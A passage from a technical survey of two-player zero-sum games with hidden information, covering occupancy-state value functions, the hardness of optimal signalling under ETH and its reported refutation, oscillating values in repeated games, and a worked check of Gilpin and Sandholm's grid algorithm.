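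A guessing game shows the shape. Player 1 has type A with probability p and otherwise type B. Player 2 independently has type A with probability q. Each player sees only their own type, and both guess the other's type once. Player 1 wins 1 for a correct guess and pays 1 if player 2 guesses correctly. A player's own type is no help in guessing the other's, so each names the likelier one, and the value is

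V(p, q) = max(q, 1 − q) − max(p, 1 − p).

| | q = 0 | q = 1/2 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| p = 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| p = 1 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |

In the middle column, the value at p = 1/2 is 0, which is above −1/2, the average of the values at the two ends, so V is not convex. The same entry is below 1/2, the average of the values at the two ends of the middle row, so V is not concave either. The centre of the table is a saddle point, where player 1's value is highest if only p varies and lowest if only q varies.

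The theorem can fail if the conditional does not stay fixed. In the guessing game with p = 3/4 and q = 0, player 1 always guesses correctly and player 2 does so with probability 3/4, so the value is 1/4. The value is also 1/4 when p = 1/4 and q = 1. In the occupancy state halfway between these two, the types are correlated and differ with probability 3/4. Each player then guesses correctly with probability 3/4, so the value is 0, whereas concavity would require at least 1/4. Player 1's marginal moves along a straight line between the two states, but the conditional changes as well.

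This limits the theorem's use in computation, because changing player 2's decision rule usually changes c₁. The value computed at one occupancy state extends only to others with the same conditional. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines the theorem with a limit on how fast V can change, which gives looser bounds at occupancy states with other conditionals.

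### A maximum of concave functions

Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, give a form of V that holds at every occupancy state. Fix player 1's strategy for the remaining stages. For each history h₂ of player 2, take the slice of the occupancy state that belongs to it,

b(s, h₁) = σ(s, h₁, h₂).

From h₂ onwards, player 2 has finitely many deterministic plans. Each plan yields player 1 an amount that is linear in the slice, with one coefficient α(s, h₁) for each state and history of player 1. Collect these lists of coefficients in a set Γ. Player 2 uses the worst plan for player 1 after each history, so player 1's strategy guarantees a sum of minima of linear functions, which is concave in σ. Player 1 then chooses the best strategy:

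V(σ) = max over Γ of Σ_{h₂} min over α in Γ of Σ_{s,h₁} α(s, h₁)·σ(s, h₁, h₂).

Each set Γ is finite, but player 1 has a continuum of randomised strategies and each has its own set.

In the guessing game with independent types, two strategies of player 1 are enough to determine V. Always guessing A guarantees q − max(p, 1 − p), and always guessing B guarantees 1 − q − max(p, 1 − p). Both are concave in (p, q), and V is the larger of the two. The formula also yields half of the 2016 theorem. When c₂ is fixed, each slice scales in proportion to m₂(h₂), so each minimum is linear in m₂. The value is a maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex in m₂.

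Being a maximum of concave functions is by itself a weak restriction, because any function with a bounded slope can be written this way by placing the tip of a steep downward cone at each point of its graph. The formula is useful because each concave function corresponds to a strategy of player 1 and is therefore a valid lower bound on V at every occupancy state.

The value also satisfies a recursion from stage to stage:

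V(σ) = max over d₁, min over d₂ of [expected stage payoff + V(σ′)].

For a fixed d₂, the factor d₁(a₁|h₁) cancels out of player 1's next conditional. So d₁ affects only player 1's next marginal, and does so linearly, which makes the bracket concave in d₁. By symmetry, the bracket is convex in d₂ when d₁ is fixed. The stage problem therefore has a saddle point. However, the linear pieces that describe V as a function of m₁ are valid for only one conditional, and the conditional depends on d₂. Player 1's problem cannot be written as one fixed linear program without knowing d₂, and player 2's problem depends on d₁ in the same way.

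The maximum over Γ reflects the same coupling. Player 1 chooses d₁, player 2 chooses d₂, and player 1 then chooses the best continuation Γ for the occupancy state that both rules produced. When only player 1 was informed, the future value was a minimum of linear functions, so player 2 made all the choices after d₁ and duality could merge them into one program. When both players are informed, player 2 chooses d₂ after player 1 chooses d₁ but before player 1 chooses Γ.

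One could treat the stage as a matrix game with a row for each deterministic decision rule of player 1. With two actions and two observations, a player has 64 possible histories after three stages, which makes 2⁶⁴ rules, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) avoids listing them by splitting the calculation into two steps. A planner first picks player 1's decision rule d₁ and records player 1's action in an intermediate occupancy state, σ(s, h₁, h₂)·d₁(a₁|h₁). Once d₁ is fixed, player 2's reply can be computed separately for each history h₂, and linear programs can handle each step. The players still move simultaneously. The programs are polynomial in the number of stored lists α, but that number can become large. Later sampling methods build on this two-step division.

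### A correct value without a safe strategy

Even a planner who knows V exactly may not know how to play. Delage and colleagues show this with matching pennies, played in two steps. Player 1 chooses heads or tails, and player 2 then chooses without seeing player 1's choice. Player 1 wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 otherwise.

Let x be the probability that player 1 chose heads. If player 2 knows x, they pick the less likely side, so the value at the second step is −|2x − 1|. Player 1 therefore chooses x = 1/2, and the value of the game is 0. Against x = 1/2, all of player 2's replies earn the same, including always playing heads. But in the original game, if player 2 always plays heads, player 1 can choose heads and win 1 every time. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 only by playing each side with probability 1/2, and the value at x = 1/2 does not distinguish this reply from always playing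 heads.

The error comes from treating player 1's earlier decision rule as settled. A planner who works with occupancy states knows that rule, but player 2 does not. Wiggers and colleagues reduced the POSG to a game over occupancy states by assuming that rational players can be treated as observing each other's decision rules. *HSVI for zs-POSGs using Concavity, Convexity and Lipschitz Properties* (2021) likewise presents it as a benefit that both players know the current occupancy state. In their 2022 paper, Delage and colleagues drop this assumption. In their version, neither player sees the occupancy state, and the game that starts from it is used only for calculation. They show that the value still obeys a recursion, and they pair their bounds with strategies that are valid in the original game.

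### Announcing strategies in public

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study what happens if the players announce their decision rules as they play. Everyone can then compute the joint distribution, and the game becomes one of perfect information, like chess. Nayyar and colleagues showed in 2013 that this is a sound way to find an optimal joint plan for players who share the same payoff. Opponents don't share a payoff, and announcing a decision rule changes what the later player knows.

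Sokota and colleagues prove that when the first player announces its strategy before the second player moves, an equilibrium of this announced game can correspond to strategies that are as exploitable as any in the original game. Their example is rock-paper-scissors with the stakes doubled whenever someone plays scissors. The only equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the first player announces these probabilities, every reply earns the second player 0, so always playing scissors is optimal in the announced game because the first player has already committed and cannot respond. In the original game, an opponent can respond by always playing rock, which wins 2 each time, the largest possible payoff.

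The remedy is to reward each player for randomising. Each player receives, in addition to the payoff, α times the entropy of their action probabilities, where α is a small positive number and entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. The game starting from any given joint distribution then has exactly one equilibrium. The first announced rule must belong to the equilibrium of the whole game, and because the continuation game has only one equilibrium, play after that rule must match the rest of the whole game's equilibrium. By the same argument at each later stage, a solution of the announced game also solves the original game with the same rewards.

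In rock-paper-scissors, with the reward, the second player's best reply is to choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff divided by α. The first player's equilibrium rule shifts very slightly away from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so that scissors earns the second player about 0.69α less than rock. This small difference makes the second player choose rock twice as often as scissors, as the original equilibrium requires.

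The entropy reward changes the game, so the solution is only approximate. Sokota and colleagues bound its exploitability in the original game by αT·|log ε|, where T is the number of moves and, for this reward, ε is 1 divided by the number of actions. With two moves, three actions and α = 0.01, the bound is about 0.022. In their experiment on the same game, an algorithm without the reward approached an equilibrium of the announced game, but its exploitability in the original game stayed high. With the reward and a fixed α, exploitability settled at a lower positive level, and when α shrank during the run, it fell to zero.

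### Tracking only one's own decisions

The 2025 paper by Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues keeps the original information instead. Each player tracks an occupancy set, which contains every occupancy state consistent with that player's own past decision rules. A player can compute this set without seeing any of the opponent's moves. The two players' sets share exactly one member, the true occupancy state, which neither player can identify.

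In matching pennies, player 2's set at the second step contains every x from 0 to 1. Player 2 judges each reply by its worst case over this set. Always playing heads can lose 1, while flipping a fair coin loses nothing on average, so the calculation now gives the coin flip as player 2's reply.

Escudie and colleagues prove that this reduction preserves the values and equilibria of the original game as well as its information. The proof is short because a player's occupancy set depends only on that player's own rules. A strategy in the reduced game is therefore a list of decision rules, one for each stage, which is also a strategy in the original game. However, each state of the reduced game is now a set, with a member for every sequence of rules the opponent might have used. To avoid searching over whole sets, Escudie and colleagues relate them to individual occupancy states. The value of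 player 1's set is the minimum, over its members, of the payoff earned so far plus V at that member.

The two groups disagree about what each approach has achieved. Sokota and colleagues write that computing equilibria of the unmodified announced game "carries little value" because the resulting strategies may fail in the original game. They acknowledge, however, that Delage and colleagues can extract nearly optimal strategies without adding an entropy reward. Escudie and colleagues object that reductions in which a planner sees the occupancy state break the link between the equilibria of the reduced and original games. They call Delage and colleagues' strategy tracking ad hoc, and say that Sokota and colleagues' solutions may be highly exploitable and have no formal guarantee of recovering exact equilibria. They repeat this criticism in 2026.

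The objection holds for exact equilibria, since any positive α changes the game, but it is too strong for approximate ones. The bound αT·|log ε| applies to the original game and can be made arbitrarily small by reducing α. The occupancy-set reduction leaves the payoffs unchanged, but it also relies on approximation when the game is large.

### Long repeated games

For repeated games, theorists had found the long-run value when both players are informed decades before this work on occupancy states. Suppose that player 1's type has distribution p, player 2's type independently has distribution q, both stay fixed, and both players see all actions. Let v(p, q) be the value of the average game, in which neither player uses their private information. In 1971 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved that the value per stage of the N-stage game converges as N grows. The limit W is the only function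 that satisfies both

W = cav_p min(v, W) and W = vex_q max(v, W).

For fixed q, cav_p is the concave envelope in p. For fixed p, vex_q is the convex envelope in q, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds the given one. The limit is therefore concave in p and convex in q. Player 1 still gains by splitting player 2's belief where W is above v, and player 2 gains by splitting player 1's belief where W is below v. If player 2 has only one type, the equations reduce to Aumann and Maschler's W = cav v. In the repeated guessing game, v is already concave in p and convex in q, so W = v and neither player needs to reveal anything.

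The infinite game itself may have no value. The most player 1 can guarantee is cav_p vex_q v, and the least to which player 2 can hold player 1 is vex_q cav_p v. These amounts can differ because waiting for finitely many stages doesn't change a long-run average payoff, whereas in a game with a last stage it leaves fewer stages to play. In the infinite game, a player who knows the opponent's strategy can therefore wait until the opponent has almost finished revealing information, and only then decide what to reveal.

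The following game has this gap. Each player has type A or B, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, and player 2 chooses one of four columns. The table lists player 1's payoffs in the four columns.

| Types of players 1 and 2 | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| A, B | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B, A | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B, B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

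With p and q the probabilities of type A, averaging gives a top row of ±(p − q) and a bottom row of ±(1 − p − q). The four columns contain every combination of signs, so player 2 can make both rows negative, and

v(p, q) = −min(|p − q|, |1 − p − q|).

The infinite game has no value at p = q = 1/2. If player 2 reveals first, player 1 can respond to any new q by splitting p between q and 1 − q, where v is 0, so player 2 cannot hold player 1 below 0. If player 1 reveals first, the best split moves p to 1/4 or 3/4, and player 2 can then hold the payoff to −1/4, which is the most player 1 can guarantee.

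Every N-stage game has a value, and solving the two equations gives a limit per stage of −1/8 at this prior. With p = 1/2, the limit is −q(1 − 2q) for q up to 1/4 and −1/8 for q from 1/4 to 3/4. The average game's value v is piecewise linear. With only one informed player, the limit would be the concave envelope of v, which is also piecewise linear. Here the limit is curved even though every payoff is 0, 1 or −1.

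## Why exact solutions are out of reach

Even when only player 1 is informed, a tangent can touch a curved value function at an irrational point, so a linear program cannot compute the exact answer. With many states, even a close approximation can take too long to find. If the state changes during play, the formula cav v(p) no longer applies.

### Irrational probabilities

If a linear program has rational coefficients, any optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region is rational, because a corner is the solution to a system of linear equations, which can be found using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Aumann and Maschler gave a game with rational payoffs in which player 1's only optimal strategy uses irrational probabilities. No linear program built by arithmetic from the payoffs and the prior can return that strategy.

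Adding one row to the first two-column game has the same effect.

| | A: Left | A: Right | B: Left | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extra | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | −1 |

In the average game, Extra pays p/2 − (1 − p) = 3p/2 − 1 whichever column player 2 picks. So v(p) is the larger of p(1 − p) and 3p/2 − 1, and v(1) = 1/2. The concave envelope follows the curve p(1 − p) up to some belief t, then runs straight to the height 1/2 at p = 1. The straight part must be tangent to the curve at t, where the slope is 1 − 2t, so

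t(1 − t) + (1 − 2t)(1 − t) = 1/2.

The left side simplifies to (1 − t)², which gives t = 1 − 1/√2, about 0.293.

With a prior of 1/2, player 1 splits the belief between 1 and t by revealing the state with probability 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586 when it is A and never revealing it when it is B. This earns player 1 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293 per stage, compared with 1/4 for revealing either nothing or everything. No other splitting earns as much, because the tangent touches the graph of v only at t and 1.

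Irrationality rules out an exact linear program, but an accurate answer is still possible in practice. A computer can calculate √2 to any number of digits, and rounding 0.586 leaves player 1 only slightly worse off. Larger matrices make v a ratio of higher-degree polynomials, so the tangent points may have no formula, but numerical methods can still approximate them.

### The same problem as choosing a public signal

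Evidence that accurate answers are also hard to compute comes from a signaling problem. A principal sees the hidden state and sends one public signal to two players who know only the prior. Both players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and play a zero-sum game once. In *On the Hardness of Signaling*, Dughmi (2018) studies how hard it is to choose signals that maximize player 1's expected payoff.

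After signal s, both players hold the same belief pₛ, so they play the average game at pₛ and player 1 gets v(pₛ). By the splitting lemma, choosing the signals amounts to choosing a splitting of the prior, so the principal's problem is P1 and its optimum is cav v(p). In the repeated game, player 1 takes the principal's role by drawing a signal at the start and then playing as if uninformed, so an algorithm for either problem also solves the other.

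Dughmi's graph game illustrates the difficulty. The hidden state is a vertex, and each player picks a vertex. Player 1 wins 1 if player 1's vertex is joined to the hidden one, loses ρ if player 2 picks the hidden vertex, and loses ρ if player 2 picks player 1's vertex. In one example, ρ = 5 and the graph is a large random graph in which half of all pairs of vertices are joined.

With no signal, player 1 gets about 1/2. If the signal reveals the hidden vertex, player 2 picks it and player 1 gets at most 1 − 5 = −4. Now suppose the graph contains a clique of 100 vertices (every pair is joined), and the signal reveals only that the hidden vertex is in it. Player 1 picks a random member of the clique, which is joined to the hidden vertex with probability 0.99. Player 2 picks each of these two vertices with probability at most 0.01, so player 1 gets at least 0.99 − 2 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.89.

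The principal therefore wants to divide the graph into large, densely connected groups. Finding a good division is hard, although evaluating one is easy because computing v(pₛ) takes one linear program per signal. Dughmi chose zero-sum games because their equilibria are easy to compute, so all the hardness must come from choosing the signals.

### How close a fast algorithm can get

With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, an additive ε-approximation is a splitting worth at least cav v(p) − ε. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) finds one in time polynomial in N for every fixed ε, where N is the size of the game, counting states, rows and columns. The power of N may grow as ε shrinks, as in N^(1/ε). A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) must run in time polynomial in both N and 1/ε.

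Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues prove in *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* that an additive FPTAS is NP-hard to obtain, so none exists unless P = NP. The same is true of an exact polynomial-time algorithm, because one that computed the optimal splitting digit by digit would be an FPTAS. The hardness depends on letting the number of states K grow. For fixed K, the grid algorithm in the next section runs in polynomial time.

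Their proof approaches the envelope from above. Recall the plane that gives player 2 a long-run guarantee. Among all planes l that lie nowhere below v, cav v(p) is the lowest height at p:

minimise Σₖ p(k)l(k), subject to Σₖ q(k)l(k) ≥ v(q) for every belief q.

This is a linear program with K unknowns and infinitely many constraints. The ellipsoid method can solve it given a subroutine that either confirms that a proposed plane is high enough or finds a belief q at which v exceeds the plane. In Zamir's game, the horizontal plane at height 1 is high enough and touches v at 1/4 and 3/4, so any lower horizontal plane fails.

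People normally use this equivalence to build algorithms, but Bhaskar and colleagues use it to prove hardness. They prove that an FPTAS for signalling would yield an FPTAS for maximising v(q) minus the height of the plane, and that obtaining the second is NP-hard. In one class of games they use, v(q) is the maximum over player 1's mixture x of a term xBq plus a concave term, so testing a plane means choosing the strategy x and the belief q together to maximise an expression that again contains their product.

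A PTAS is a weaker demand, and the evidence against it comes instead from the planted clique problem. In this problem, each pair of n vertices is joined with probability 1/2, then k vertices are picked at random and all joined to one another. The task is to recover those k vertices. The usual conjecture is that for some k growing faster than log n but more slowly than √n, no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with constant probability. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, extensive efforts had produced no such algorithm for cliques of order below √n by 2016.

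Dughmi used the conjecture to rule out an FPTAS. The proof plants enough cliques to roughly cover the graph, and shows that recovering a constant fraction of them is no easier than recovering one. A near-optimal signal would then reveal the cliques. But the penalty ρ has to grow with the size of the graph to stop the players from concentrating on a few vertices. Once the payoffs are scaled back to between −1 and 1, the gap between good and bad signals shrinks to about 1/log n. A PTAS only has to run in polynomial time for each fixed error, so this argument does not rule one out. Bhaskar and colleagues replace the penalty with a device that forces the players to spread out without large payoffs. The gap then stays constant, so there is no PTAS if the conjecture holds. They also found a PTAS for zero-sum games whose payoff matrices satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast payoffs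 can vary, but even for these games an FPTAS is NP-hard to obtain.

### A scheme that is almost polynomial

In 2015, Cheng and colleagues gave an approximation scheme that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which here means N^(log N) for a fixed ε, ignoring constants in the exponent. For N = 1,000 and base-2 logarithms, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10⁹ for N³.

The approximation replaces each belief q in an optimal splitting with coarser beliefs. Each coarse belief comes from drawing h states independently from q and giving each draw the weight 1/h. If h is of order (log N)/ε², then with high probability every entry of the average matrix changes by at most ε, and so does the matrix's value. The coarse beliefs average to q, so replacing q with them is a further splitting. It is therefore enough to list every belief made of h equal parts, of which there are at most N^h, and choose the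 weights with a linear program.

The quasi-polynomial scheme is of theoretical interest only. With 100 rows and 100 columns and an error of about 0.1, the standard sampling bound requires nearly 3,000 draws, and the resulting list of beliefs is too long to write down. But the scheme explains why the argument against a PTAS relies on the planted clique conjecture and not on NP-hardness. If a PTAS were NP-hard to obtain, the scheme could be used to solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, which few researchers believe is possible.

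### Rubinstein's reduction from 3-SAT

Rubinstein (2017) showed in *Honest Signaling in Zero-Sum Games Is Hard, and Lying Is Even Harder* that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), no algorithm can improve on N^(log N) time, up to lower-order factors in the exponent. ETH is the assumption that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each.

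The reduction turns a formula into a game.

1. A standard theorem (the PCP theorem) converts the formula into m variables with constraints on pairs of them. If the formula is satisfiable, some assignment meets all the constraints. Otherwise every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction. The number m exceeds the length of the formula only by a power of its logarithm.
2. Divide the variables into about √m groups of at most 2√m each, so that any two groups share only a constant number of constraints.
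3. The hidden state names a random group and random values for its variables. Each player also names a group and proposes values for it.
4. Player 1 receives a small amount δ if player 1's values are consistent with the state's, loses δ² if player 2's values are, and receives δ³ if the two players' values are consistent with each other.

The δ³ bonus makes each player want to match the state, so neither has a reason to propose nonsense. The players can always match each other only if a single assignment satisfies every constraint, and in that case the best signal includes that assignment. The state's values are random and usually fit no satisfying assignment, so the signal also includes a shift of these values that makes them fit. Extra payoffs make both players use this shift and choose their groups almost uniformly.

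Groups of √m variables are large enough because, by the birthday paradox, two random groups of that size have a constant chance of sharing a constraint. If the formula is satisfiable, some signal guarantees player 1 at least δ − δ² + δ³. If it is unsatisfiable, no signal gives player 1 more than δ − δ² + (1 − c)δ³, where c is a positive constant. These bounds differ by cδ³, so an algorithm that estimates cav v(p) with error below cδ³/2 decides 3-SAT, even if it never outputs a splitting.

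The game is large because a player must be able to propose any values for up to 2√m variables. It has N = 2^Θ(√m) strategies, so m is of order (log N)². An algorithm running in time N^(o(log N)), with enough slack to absorb the logarithmic factors, would decide 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n)), contradicting the ETH.

Rubinstein also proves that, for some constant ε, it is NP-hard to approximate the optimum within a factor of 1 − ε. This result concerns relative error and requires games in which player 1's payoffs can be positive or negative, so it does not settle whether an additive approximation scheme exists.

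### After the refutation of the ETH

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm that an internal Claude model found in October 2026. OpenAI published another in the same month. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives its running time as 2^O(n·log log n/√log n) times a polynomial.

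Rubinstein's theorem is still a valid implication, but its premise is false. That does not make the conclusion false, as Fortnow points out about such results in general, but proving the lower bound now requires another assumption. The new algorithms also do not speed up the search for signals, because the reduction only turns formulas into games.

The new exponent is smaller than n by only a slowly growing factor, and still larger than n^0.99 for large n. It therefore does not rule out the Satisfiability Hypothesis, proposed by Stearns and Hunt in 1990, that no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any constant ε > 0. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves a general theorem for transferring lower bounds from this hypothesis. The paper does not discuss signalling, but its theorem allows reductions that take up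 to 2^(L^α) steps for a fixed α < 1, and Rubinstein's reduction takes 2^(L^(1/2+o(1))), which is within this limit.

Since log N is L^(1/2+o(1)), an algorithm for the game that runs in time 2^((log N)^(2−ε)) would decide 3-SAT in time 2^(L^(1−ε/2+o(1))). The next table shows what follows from Rubinstein's reduction under progressively weaker assumptions.

| Time in which no algorithm decides 3-SAT | Status of the assumption | Consequence for games of size N |
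|---|---|---|
| 2^(cL), for some c > 0 | False | Rubinstein's original bound |
| 2^(L/(log L)^c), for some c > 1/2 | Open | Rubinstein's bound, with more logarithmic factors lost |
| 2^(L^(1−ε)), for every ε > 0 | Open | No algorithm in time N^((log N)^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0 |
| 2^(L^c), for some c > 1/2 | Open | No PTAS |

The assumption in the second row is one of a family that Li proposed after the refutation, as Brunner and colleagues report. This assumption would preserve Rubinstein's theorem as stated, because the theorem already ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent.

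A much weaker assumption is enough to rule out a PTAS. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests replacing the ETH with the assumption that 3-SAT has no 2^(n^c) algorithm for some c between 0 and 1. A polynomial in N is only 2^(L^(1/2+o(1))), so any c above 1/2 is enough if n measures the formula's total size. If c is 1/2 or less, Rubinstein's reduction yields nothing. If n counts only variables, as in the ETH, even a c slightly above 1/2 may not be enough, because a formula can have far more clauses than variables and the size of the instance the reduction produces grows with both.

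So a quasi-polynomial running time is still close to the best possible, under a weaker and quite plausible assumption. Only one of the other hardness results used the ETH. Bhaskar and colleagues used it to rule out a PTAS for finding the belief at which v itself is highest, and that result needs a new premise too.

OpenAI's algorithm does not change what can be computed in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

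### A state that moves

All these hardness results concern cav v(p), and therefore games whose state never changes. Renault proved in 2006 that a uniform value still exists when the state follows a Markov chain that the players cannot influence and player 1 sees each new state. However, no formula as simple as the concave envelope is known for that value.

Hörner, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille showed in 2010 that the difficulty arises even in a simple game. They took the first two-column game and let the state stay the same with probability r after each stage, and switch otherwise, with r between 1/2 and 1. At r = 1/2 the states are independent across stages, so revealing the current state doesn't hurt player 1 later, and the value is the one-shot value, 1/2. At r = 1 the state is fixed, and with equal priors the value is 1/4. For r up to 2/3, they found that the value is r/(4r − 1).

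The formula comes from a simple strategy. Suppose A is the more likely state, with probability q. In state B, player 1 always plays Bottom. In state A, player 1 plays Top with probability (1 − q)/q and Bottom otherwise. Either column then gives an expected payoff of 1 − q, which is the one-shot value at that belief. Top appears with the same probability, 1 − q, and reveals that the state is A. So the expected payoff at each stage equals the probability that the state is revealed, and the long-run average payoff is 1 divided by the mean number of stages between revelations.

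After a revelation, the next stage starts with belief r in the revealed state. If player 1 plays Bottom instead, the belief in A falls to (2q − 1)/q before the state has its chance to switch. When r is at most 2/3, that is always enough to make B at least as likely as A at the next stage, and the two states swap roles. Let Sₙ be the probability that n stages pass without a revelation. Then S₀ = 1, S₁ = r and

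Sₙ₊₁ = (2 − 3r)Sₙ + (2r − 1)Sₙ₋₁.

Adding up all the Sₙ gives a mean gap of (4r − 1)/r. The value is the reciprocal, r/(4r − 1), which is 3/7 (about 0.43) at r = 0.6 and 0.4 at r = 2/3.

When r is above 2/3, the roles no longer swap every time. State A can remain the more likely state after player 1 plays Bottom, depending on r and on the whole run of stages since the last revelation. The recurrence then changes from stage to stage, and no single formula of this kind covers the remaining values of r. In 2017, Bressaud and Quas used tools from the theory of dynamical systems to prove that the strategy stays optimal up to about r = 0.719 and is no longer optimal at a value near 0.7328. This work was for a game with only two states, two rows and two columns. Solving long finite games can still approximate the game's value for a given r.

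### Limits without a formula, and games without a limit

A quantity is semi-algebraic if finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities define it. For example, √2 is the positive solution of x² = 2, and a computer can store it exactly by storing this definition. The irrational values of cav v(p) are also semi-algebraic and can be stored the same way. In Shapley's stochastic games, where both players see the state, the discounted value is a semi-algebraic function of the discount rate λ. Bewley and Kohlberg used this in 1976 to prove that the discounted value converges as λ goes to zero.

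Both properties can fail when the state is hidden. Mertens and Zamir showed in 1981 that when both players have private information, the limit value can be transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with integer coefficients, even if the state never changes. If the state can change, the limit may not exist. Mertens conjectured in 1986 that it always exists in finite zero-sum repeated games, but Bruno Ziliotto disproved this with a seven-state game. The players take turns choosing between two actions, and both see the actions, the payoffs and the same public signals. The discounted value keeps oscillating as λ shrinks, even though neither player has private information.

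Roughly, both players gain by waiting until their shared belief in some state is small, but waiting also reduces their payoff. The best stopping belief is of order √λ, while the beliefs they can reach are spaced at fixed ratios. Consider a simplified loss of x/√λ + √λ/x for stopping at belief x, where x must be a power of 1/4. If √λ is itself a power of 1/4, the lowest loss is 2. If √λ is twice such a power, the nearest reachable beliefs are off by a factor of 2 and the lowest loss is 2.5. As λ approaches 0, the lowest loss keeps oscillating between 2 and 2.5. Ziliotto's game sets one player's problem of this kind against the other's, and its value oscillates too.

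The example also refutes a second conjecture of Mertens, that if player 1 is better informed than player 2, player 1 can guarantee the limit value in the long run. In games where the players influence a hidden state, there may be no single value for very patient players, so an algorithm has to fix the number of stages or the discount rate first.

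## Gilpin and Sandholm's grid algorithm

Gilpin and Sandholm turn P1 into a linear program by fixing the candidate beliefs in advance on an evenly spaced grid. Their paper was the first to develop algorithms for these repeated games, and it covers Aumann and Maschler's model with one informed player and long-run average payoffs. It contains no experiments, so the only support for the algorithm is its proof, which has two errors. With five or more states, the algorithm can fall short of its stated accuracy unless the grid is made finer.

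### The steps

1. Rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, by subtracting the smallest entry and dividing by the range. This leaves both players' optimal strategies unchanged.
2. Choose an accuracy ε and let C be 1/ε, rounded up.
3. List every belief whose K probabilities are all multiples of 1/C.
4. For each belief pᵢ on the list, compute v(pᵢ) with the linear program for a matrix game.
5. Solve one more linear program, called P2, for the weights αᵢ:

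maximise Σᵢ αᵢv(pᵢ), subject to Σᵢ αᵢpᵢ = p, with all αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

The optimal value of P2 is the algorithm's estimate of the game's value. P2 always has a solution, because the grid includes the K beliefs that put probability 1 on a single state, and any prior is an average of these. Every solution is a splitting that player 1 can carry out, so the estimate never exceeds cav v(p). The averaging constraint consists of K equations, which already force the weights to sum to 1, so a corner solution of P2 uses at most K grid beliefs, however many the grid contains.

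Gilpin and Sandholm evaluate each belief on the grid once, which takes 5,151 evaluations with three states and C = 100, and then use P2 to combine them. Grid methods, a standard last resort for hard optimisation problems, usually evaluate the objective at every combination of values of the unknowns. That would be infeasible for P1, which has four unknown beliefs in this example and therefore about 7 × 10¹⁴ combinations before any choice of weights.

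### A run on Zamir's game

The next table gives the algorithm's output, in the original units, for several grids on Zamir's game at p = 1/2, where the true value is 1.

| C | Best pair of grid beliefs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 and 3/4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/5 and 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 7 | 2/7 and 5/7 | 6/7 |
| 8 | 1/4 and 3/4 | 1 |

A finer grid can give a worse answer. The peaks of v are at 1/4 and 3/4, so the output is exact only when C is a multiple of 4. Doubling C cannot lower the output, because the new grid contains every point of the old one.

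Payoffs in this game run from −2 to 4, so an error of ε on the rescaled payoffs is 6ε in the original units. For C = 5, the algorithm guarantees an error of at most 1.2, and the actual error is 0.2.

The gap is wider when v is smooth near the best beliefs. In the three-row game whose optimal strategy is irrational, a grid with C = 10 and a prior of 1/2 gives 0.29286, while the true value is 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29289. The best grid belief, 0.3, is close to the tangent point at 0.293, and near that point the loss shrinks with the square of the distance from it.

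### Checking the guarantee

Gilpin and Sandholm state that the output is within ε of the true value. In their proof, they start from an optimal solution of P1, move each belief to the nearest grid point and keep the weights. They then argue that v changes by no more than the largest change in any single probability, which is at most 1/C.

Moving the beliefs to grid points can break the constraint that they average to the prior. In Zamir's game with a prior of 0.4 and C = 5, the optimal beliefs are 1/4 and 3/4, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Their nearest grid points are 0.2 and 0.8, which average to 0.38 with those weights, so player 1 cannot produce this mixture.

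Spreading each belief over the corners of its grid cell solves the problem. In the example, 1/4 becomes 0.2 with weight 3/4 and 0.4 with weight 1/4, and 3/4 becomes 0.8 with weight 3/4 and 0.6 with weight 1/4. The average stays at 0.4. This mixture is worth 0.7, and P2 finds a better one worth 0.8.

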